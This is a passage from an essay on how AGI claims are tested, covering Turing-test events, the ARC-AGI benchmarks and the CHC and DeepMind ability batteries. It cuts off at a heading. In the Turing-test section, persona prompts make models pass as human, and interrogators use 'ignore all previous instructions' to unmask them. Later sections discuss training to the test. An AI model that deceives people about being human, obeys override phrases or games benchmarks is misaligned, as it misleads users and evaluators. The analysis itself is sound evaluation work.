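Three years later, Goostman became famous for passing the Turing test. The program played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy at an event that the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. One judge wrote in Communications of the ACM that each of the 30 judges held five five-minute chats with a human and a program side by side. Goostman convinced ten of them, or 33%, that it was human. It had convinced 25% of judges in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012, according to the organisers' post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that this was the first time a program had passed the test.

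The Reading organisers based their 30% pass mark on Turing's forecast that, by about 2000, interrogators would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly. This reinterpretation made the test easier to pass by turning a guess about the year 2000 into a definition of success. The whimsical program of 1991 had already met that standard comfortably. The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* set the 30% beside Turing's original wording, which compares the machine's success with a human player's.

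The margin was also small. If one of the ten judges had decided otherwise, Goostman would have scored exactly 30%. That score would have passed under the rule given by The Conversation ("at least 30%") but failed under the one in Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) ("more than 30%").

Other critics discounted the result because posing as a foreign child gave the program an excuse for odd answers and gaps in knowledge. This did weaken the evidence, but it broke none of Turing's rules. Proudfoot, who denies that Goostman passed, quotes him as allowing the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Nobody had the authority to decide whether the test had been passed. New Atlas (2014) reworded its story on 10 June because of the controversy, while BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* still describes the event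 as the first pass.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Later claims had much better evidence. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego had people chat for five minutes with one partner, either a human or a machine. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore passed if the standard is a 50% chance rate, but not if it had to be judged human as often as real people were.

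A judge who talks to one partner at a time can also call every partner human. Jones and Bergen prevented this with a three-party experiment, which they first reported in 2025 and later published, with a longer replication, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at once on a split screen, then had to say which was the human. An interrogator who couldn't tell them apart would choose the machine half the time, so the pass mark was 50%.

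The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness, which gave 1,023 games after exclusions. Games lasted up to five minutes and had a median of eight messages. Some language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona from five candidates after a trial with seven models. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in the experiment to check that interrogators were paying attention.

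| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

To address the complaint that five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 new participants and compulsory 15-minute conversations, in which people exchanged nearly three times as many messages. Interrogators chose GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, as the human 59% of the time. They chose LLaMa 56% of the time, as before, and ELIZA 17%. The extra time helped people identify ELIZA but not the language models. Jones and Bergen left it to future work to try longer tests, expert interrogators, training and rewards for correct answers.

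GPT-4.5 passed the test when its prompt gave it a persona and failed without one. Jones and Bergen argue that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems right for a test of what a system *can* do. But a few lines of text changed the result, so anyone who reports a verdict on GPT-4.5 has to report the prompt as well.

GPT-4.5's score of 73% is also strange because people who can't tell a machine from a human should choose each about half the time. Interrogators who reversed their judgments would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen answer that some humans also seem more human than others, so a machine need only be more convincing than most. This is reasonable, but it means a machine can pass even if people can tell it from a human, as long as they don't choose the human more often.

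The conversations were also very different from Turing's oral examination. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either tactic. Not knowing an answer sometimes helped a witness seem human, because interrogators expected a machine to know it.

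Many people responded by discounting the result. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The Royal Society, which had hosted Goostman, also held a meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. Ball reports in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* that the speakers there more or less agreed that the test was meaningless and always had been. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the audience that imitation "is not the essence of intelligence". Others wanted different conditions. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* would not speak of a pass until a system had met stricter ones, and Ng's test replaces the conversation with work.

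### The long, informed, adversarial test

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, had already written the best-known stricter version in July 2022, as a question on the prediction site Metaculus titled *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* "Long" means the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means every judge and human participant has expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI, while the humans do their best to show they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

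Suppose that ten judges each rank an AI and five humans from most to least human. The AI passes if at least five judges (half) place it above at least one person (a fifth of the humans), so it fails only if six or more put it last. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would each put it last one time in six, so the AI would pass about 99.8% of the time if they judged independently.

This pass mark is more lenient than the rest of the test suggests. The AI would still pass if five of the ten judges correctly named it as the impostor, three times as many as guessing would produce on average. Even if each judge had a 70% chance of putting it last, it would pass about 15% of the time. The test is difficult almost entirely because of the two hours and the experts.

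Barnett's wording removes some discretion, because it rules out passing off a five-minute chat as a long test and sets the pass mark before the votes are counted. But the organisers still decide how many humans take part. The AI must beat at least a fifth of them, which means one of five but two of six. The organisers also choose the participants, and the one person the AI needs to beat could be someone like Cynthia Clay, whom three judges took for a computer. Experts should be better at avoiding this, but somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. Metaculus also excludes tests with conflicts of interest, and many of the people who know most about current AI work for the companies that build it. Metaculus administrators judge whether a test was well designed and met the criteria.

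Expert judges would look for inhuman speed, breadth of knowledge and reluctance to lie, so a system could fail for reasons unrelated to general ability. Turing saw this difficulty in 1950, and it is greater for systems that know far more than any one person. Metaculus still lists the question as open, with a median forecast of May 2029.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on a two-hour test twenty years before Barnett. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The total stake of $20,000 goes to a charity the winner chooses.

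*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Each of three judges questions one computer and three humans by text, and interviews each of them for two hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans. This threshold is higher than Barnett's, which with the same numbers would require two judges to each rank the AI above one human, but Kurzweil and Kapor did not require expert judges. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market on a "high quality" Turing test, suggests either version as its criterion, though a system could pass one and fail the other.

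Kurzweil and Kapor left discretionary decisions to a three-member committee. Each of them, or a stand-in, has a seat, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. The committee appoints the judges and the humans and writes the detailed procedure. It will also have to fill gaps in the rules, which require at least three trials per session, for instance, but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. Kurzweil and Kapor can together change the general rules if they find them inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable. "Unfair" could cover almost anything, so most of the protection comes from the committee's balance rather than the wording.

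Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test is still open. A pass would have won him the bet, but after the Goostman event he found the program lacking and did not claim victory. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims. Forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question about the bet (2020) put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85%.

### Was the criterion moved?

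People who say that critics moved the criterion can cite Turing in support. His forecast specified five minutes of questioning and an average interrogator, and he also wanted jurors who were not experts and allowed tricks. Jones and Bergen describe their five-minute version with lay judges as the one most widely regarded as standard, and many people had that version in mind when they said that machines could not pass. Requiring two hours and a panel of experts changes the conditions, and the expert panel reverses Turing's choice of non-expert jurors.

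The other reading is that Turing's argument always needed a test as demanding as an oral examination, and that the weak versions, such as a few messages about someone's weekend, fall short of that. Turing seems to have distinguished the two, since he expected the five-minute result in about fifty years but thought that a machine would need at least a hundred to stand a chance with no questions barred. The objections are old, too. Shieber was already citing the philosopher Ned Block's complaint that the test measures only the ability to fool people, and James Moor's proposal to treat it as a source of evidence and not as a definition. ELIZA's score gives Block's complaint some independent support, because judges chose a program with almost no ability of any kind over a real person in nearly a quarter of the short games.

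The second reading describes Turing's argument better, but the first is right about how people used the test. Whether a critic acted in bad faith depends on what they said before a machine passed. Kurzweil and Kapor chose a two-hour test in 2002, and Barnett did the same in 2022, so none of them was reacting to GPT-4.5. Someone who accepted the five-minute test until a machine passed it, and only then asked for two hours, changed the criterion, even if the new one is better.

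A pass in the longer, two-hour test would be much harder to attribute to gullible judges. But it would not answer Marcus's objection, which is to imitation itself.

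## Does a single test invite narrow optimisation?

*Narrow optimisation* means raising a test score without raising the general ability the test is meant to measure. The persona prompt that got GPT-4.5 through the Turing test did this, since it improved the score without making the model more intelligent. People who want to pass a test usually try easy methods like this first.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the law also applies to a school that drills its pupils on past papers because its funding depends on exam results. AI developers have a similar incentive, since a high score on a famous benchmark is good advertising. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) mentions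 the common complaint that companies "train to the test" for marketing.

Suppose a developer can raise general ability by one point for $10 million, or skill at a particular test by one point for $2 million. If the verdict depends on that test alone, the specific skill is five times cheaper. If the verdict depends on the average of ten tests, a point of general ability still adds a full point, because it helps on every test, but a point of skill at one test adds only a tenth of a point. Raising the average by a point through specific skills then costs $20 million, twice as much as through general ability. The battery loses this advantage if one kind of preparation helps with several tests at once.

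### How much a high score reveals

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a system's score is the sum of its general ability, g, and its skill at the particular test, s. Among the systems that take the test, g and s are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. For a system that scores S, the best estimate of its general ability is

expected g = S × var(g) / (var(g) + var(s)),

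where the variance, var, measures how widely systems differ. If they differ mainly in general ability, a high score probably reflects general ability. If they differ mainly in how hard their developers prepared, it probably reflects preparation.

Set var(g) to 1 and take a system that scores 3. The table gives its expected general ability in four cases.

| Test | Variance of the test-specific part | Expected g at a score of 3 |
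|---|---|---|
| One test, preparation matters little | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| One test, preparation matters a lot | 4 | 0.6 |
| Average of ten tests, unrelated skills | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Average of ten tests, skills correlated at 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

Averaging ten tests helps because unrelated skills partly cancel out, which cuts the variance from 4 to 4/10. If the skills correlate at 0.5, perhaps because the same practice material helps on every test, the variance falls only to 4 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 2.2. Adding more tests would hardly help, since expected g would be only 1 even with infinitely many.

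The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of batteries, because averaging 3 on ten tests is rarer than scoring 3 on one. In the model, about 9% of systems would score at least 3 on the single test where preparation matters a lot, but only about 0.6% would average at least 3 on ten such tests with unrelated skills. Everyone also prepares for a test once it becomes famous, but the model includes only differences in preparation between systems. If average test-specific skill rises from 0 to 1 while its variance stays at 4, expected g at a score of 3 falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Real scores stop at 100%, and nobody knows the variance of s for any real benchmark. The model also assumes that general ability is a single quantity, which many people dispute.

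### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a benchmark in 2019 to make preparation useless. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can raise it with more training data. Similarly, two students may get the same exam mark, one after an afternoon's study and the other after a year's, and the mark alone does not show the difference. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he runs with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop and others, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

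The benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. The solver needs no language or facts, only ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects, simple geometry and counting. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

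The puzzles were much harder for computers. In 2020 the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written rules, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5%. Language models did badly until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, and several models now score 98.5%.

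ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve more steps. An average puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% in April 2025. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a harness by the company Poetiq had raised Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, according to ARC Prize (2025). GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026.

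ARC Prize kept the official test puzzles hidden so that models could not memorise the answers. But the hidden puzzles closely resembled the public ones. A developer could therefore have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. Chollet and colleagues think something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, they cite a puzzle given to Gemini 3 Deep Think as bare numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the benchmark's colour code. The researchers could not determine how much such familiarity had raised scores.

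### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each level adds to the earlier ones.

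The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²,

with a cap for levels on which the AI is much faster than people. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

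To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco, without telling them that the games were for AI. Each person got one attempt at a game they had never seen. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts at the public games, and people completed the game in only 145 of them (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score on those games at 48%, so a score of 100% is far above what one ordinary person would get.

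When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 did no better in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how both models failed. They often identified what a key did without working out the rule behind it, and they mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout. Sometimes they finished a level by luck, then applied a wrong conclusion from it to the next.

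Scores then rose from under 1% to 100% in less than eight months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on 24 July, GPT-6 at almost 100% on 2 September and GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores were an artefact that would disappear once models had better memory. Memory did turn out to be a large part of the explanation.

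### One model, two scores

ARC Prize originally gave every model the same bare setup. The model saw the screen, chose an action and could carry its written reply forward to the next turn. OpenAI examined how GPT-5.6 Sol played in this setup and found that its private reasoning was discarded after every action. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

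OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the amount of text it produced fell to about a sixth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them.

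When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the 55 hidden games it uses for commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness, under which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports similar gaps for other models, and the table combines his figures with ARC Prize's.

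| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 in the standard setup but slightly behind it with the adapter.

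Most of the improvement in OpenAI's score came from the model. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, which no change of memory settings can explain. With both memory settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, whereas Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games that ARC Prize designed to be harder. Sceptics have focused on the gap between Astra's scores with the two harnesses, but the title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) is too strong. Whether Astra beat the benchmark still depends on the harness. ARC Prize had said that an AI would beat it by matching human efficiency on games it had never seen, and Astra did so with only one of them.

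The adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people, who kept their memories throughout the test. It also made Astra's score almost independent of reasoning effort. Across six effort levels, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, and it now reports both results. By early December, no model had scored above 81.2% in the standard setup.

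### Narrow or general?

High scores on version 2 revealed little about performance on version 3, which is a good reason to suspect narrow gains. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 and 7.8% on version 3. The gap persisted in smaller models even after Astra. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Both benchmarks are supposed to measure how well a system copes with novelty, so a system that was good at this in general should not have scored so much lower when the format changed. Poor memory explains part of the drop, since static puzzles don't require a system to remember earlier moves. But OpenAI's two settings raised GPT-5.6's version 3 score only to 38.3%, so they can't explain all of it.

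Specialised programs that need little computing power also score surprisingly well on the older puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 7 million parameters that reaches 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. (Leading language models have at least hundreds of billions of parameters.) In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of version 2, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Nobody would call either system generally intelligent. Their scores show that some of the points are available without general ability, though not that a large model's 95% is narrow.

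Competitors have also used engineering to reach high scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports scores of 87.22 on version 2 and 75.56 on version 3 for systems built around an openly available language model. On version 3, the agents test hypotheses with short bursts of moves and write confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code into files. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary design and training choices, not to any single component. Much of the intelligence behind such scores is presumably the engineer's, though keeping a record of failed hypotheses is also useful for learning most other things.

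The main evidence for general gains is how Astra played. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of rules and invented shorthand to track them, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate trial with a code interpreter, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze, then added programs for combat and moving guards as it met them. This is nearly the opposite of the failures in the spring, when models noticed an effect but missed the rule. The memory settings were also not specific to the benchmark.

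Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% within about ten weeks. This could have happened because the three companies improved their models' general ability at the same time, or because they all trained their models on many small invented games after seeing the benchmark in March. Practice of that kind could carry over to the hidden games. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without knowing what the companies trained on. It would help if testers ran already finished models on a new set of games that are as easy for people as the current ones but have quite different mechanics.

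The ability is most likely real but limited in range. Astra can learn a small, closed game very quickly from scratch, which models could not do in March. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, contrasts the result with a study in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to do open-ended research. They wrote code and ran experiments competently, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers. Those agents were not Astra, so the study is weak evidence about Astra's own limits, but it does show that a research project is much more demanding than a puzzle game.

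### Do new versions redefine AGI?

ARC Prize has twice replaced its test with a harder one and plans a fourth version for early 2027, but its definition of AGI has stayed the same. It said at launch, and repeated in September, that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. On this account, each version is an indicating test, which ARC Prize replaces when it stops being informative. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target", so its readers should not have expected the third version to be the last.

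Some of ARC Prize's other statements are less careful. It has written that we can declare that AGI has arrived when an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". In April, it published its human results with the comment that we do not yet have AGI and that "This dataset is the receipt." Five months later it reported that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" by the benchmark's own measure of efficiency, but still declined to call it AGI. This is consistent, because the full definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire and the games cover only a few, and a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But someone who took the shorter statements at face value could reasonably feel that the standard had changed.

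ARC Prize changed the rules of version 3 after launch, and both changes made it easier to do well. The original baseline, as The Decoder described it, was the second-best of ten first-time players. In April ARC Prize lowered it to the median player, because one unlucky early choice could ruin a score against the stricter baseline. It also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. It estimated that the two changes together added half a percentage point to scores. This changed no verdicts at the time, because no model was close to passing, but the claim that Astra surpassed human efficiency uses the lower baseline. Astra beat the median by enough that it would probably have done well against the old baseline too.

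The other change was to the harness. At launch, ARC Prize said it would not use one for official scores because a future AGI would not need task-specific help. The Provider Adapter arguably respects that reasoning, since it gives no help specific to the games. Still, ARC Prize adopted it after results had come out and a company with an obvious interest had complained. ARC Prize was right to label the two sets of scores separately, because anyone who prefers the original conditions can still use the scores from them.

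Chollet has also proposed a single criterion that stays the same when a beaten benchmark is replaced. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived once it is "simply impossible" to come up with tasks that ordinary people find easy and machines can't do well. The disadvantage is that no test result can show that this criterion has been met, because somebody might think of another such task later. At best, people could infer that AGI had arrived after many capable designers had tried for a long time to find one and failed.

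The criterion at least limits what ARC Prize can put in the next version, because the tasks have to be easy for ordinary people. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas, and ARC Prize has mentioned open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself) as subjects for future benchmarks. Most people have never invented anything important, and nobody has redesigned their own brain. If ordinary people also fail the new tasks, a machine's failure won't show that it falls short of AGI in Chollet's sense, and treating that failure as proof would make the standard stricter. ARC Prize could avoid the problem by trying the tasks on the public first, as it did for version 3.

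### Making preparation harder

Hidden tasks are the most common defence against narrow optimisation. They stop a model from memorising answers, but the first two versions of ARC-AGI suggest that models can still learn the type of question. For version 3, ARC Prize therefore made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different. It also kept most games hidden, whereas version 2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one. Its early trials suggest that this makes preparation less reliable. Researchers developed harnesses on three public games, and one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

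Because the games are hidden, outsiders can't check the result. ARC Prize doesn't release them for general academic use, so academic work such as *Schema* (2026) relies on the 25 public games. These are a poor substitute, because ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves. The hidden games aren't completely secret either, since testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers, and ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of leaks. It keeps another 55 games for its competition, in which programs run without internet access. The winner there scored 72.56% in 2026, and all the scores near 100% come from the less secure set.

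Scoring by efficiency defends against brute force. ARC Prize saw the need for such a defence in a 2025 preview. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the preview ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. The two best entries explored as many actions as they could, hoping to win by chance. That strategy scores almost nothing under the squared formula. ARC Prize also expected efficiency to separate humans from machines for some time, but once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

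The bigger weakness is that the formula counts only what happens after the game begins. Chollet's definition is about how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill, but a model that had practised on a million similar games would get the same score for the same play as one that had never seen a game. The formula also leaves out the cost of computation, which ARC Prize publishes next to the score. Astra's run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

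The third defence is to have judges write new tasks after the developer has finished the system, as in Ng's proposed test or Turing's original conversation. Developers can still prepare for the kinds of question a judge is likely to ask, and the advantage this gives them does not average out over many tasks, as the luck in a judge's choices does. It is also hard to make sure the tasks are fair. ARC Prize developed 414 candidate games and recorded 2,893 attempts by people to arrive at its 135 games. A judge who wrote new tasks for each model without testing them on people would not know whether a failure came from a weak model or an unreasonable task.

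## How does a battery reach a verdict, and where can the verdict be changed?

If general intelligence means a broad range of abilities, testing it takes a battery, because no single task covers that range. A battery also makes it less useful to prepare a system for one kind of task. The persona prompt that got GPT-4.5 through the Turing test would not have helped it with geometry or with remembering last week's conversation. And when a system falls short, its profile (its separate scores in each area) shows which abilities it lacks, whereas a failed Turing test shows only that the judges could tell it from a human.

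These are good reasons to give a system many tests, but to turn the resulting profile into a verdict, somebody still has to choose the abilities, decide how much each one counts, pick the people to compare the system with and combine the results. That person could change these choices after seeing the results.

### Ten domains at 10% each

The best-known battery for AGI was meant to keep the term's definition from shifting. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complained that the term had become a "constantly moving goalpost". They defined AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The 33 authors include Gary Marcus, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the battery.

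The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities has shaped almost all major intelligence tests for people. Psychologists built it over a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom.

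Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. They divided the domains into 47 smaller abilities, each worth between 1% and 6% of the total. The tasks are often easy for people, such as spotting typos, judging whether two nonsense words rhyme, and summarising the ending of a story from the day before.

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
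|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

This profile is very jagged, since GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but could not store new memories. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models, so anyone applying the battery to newer systems had to do the grading themselves.

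A score of 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that this score represents someone who has mastered every area they test, not someone with a college degree. This is stricter than "well-educated adult" suggests, because many graduates can't do calculus or keep a musical beat.

They also warn that the total could mislead. A system that scores 90% might have no long-term memory storage, and this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores.

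The battery's threshold for AGI is 100%, and no domain can contribute more than 10%, so a system passes only if it completes every domain. At that threshold, adding the domain scores, taking the lowest one, or applying any set of positive weights gives the same verdict. The choice of rule matters to people who use the total to measure progress, or who would accept 90% as close enough.

### DeepMind's levels and faculties

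Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI (2023) rates systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes it, a general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo counts as Virtuoso but narrow. The AI systems of 2024 were only "Emerging AGI", one level below Competent. Aguilera Briones identifies Competent as the level that fits most earlier ideas of AGI.

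According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the levels depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, and physical skills are optional. But the framework has no fixed list of tasks, so "most tasks" could mean many things. The writer Benjamin Todd makes a similar complaint in *Do we already have AGI?*, where he contrasts the vague demand for "a wide range" of tasks with the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues named. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the levels treat generality as all or nothing, and propose five grades of it. These grades describe systems better but add more boundaries to argue over.

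DeepMind's March 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a battery. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the AI private, independently audited tasks. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The AI's result for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms.

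Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten results into a total, and they don't name a score that would count as AGI. They would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty. They do give a condition for failing, writing that lagging behind people in any one faculty would show that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence. No one could have produced a full profile in March, because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition were still largely missing.

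DeepMind's two frameworks compare AI systems with different groups of people. The levels use *skilled* adults, whereas the newer framework uses adults in general, except those with less schooling. A system at "the 50th percentile" in translation from Polish could therefore be excellent or useless, because the median professional translator is very good at it but the median adult in most countries knows no Polish. DeepMind hasn't said that the new percentiles replace the old ones, so this difference isn't in itself a redefinition, but using the two interchangeably would be.

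Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is also rarer than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it. If scores followed normal distributions and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about one in eleven would. Burnell and colleagues describe a system with such a profile as matching at least half of the sample, but it would beat a different half in each faculty. If it were only just above the median in every faculty, most people would still outscore it in at least one.

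### Two systems with the same average

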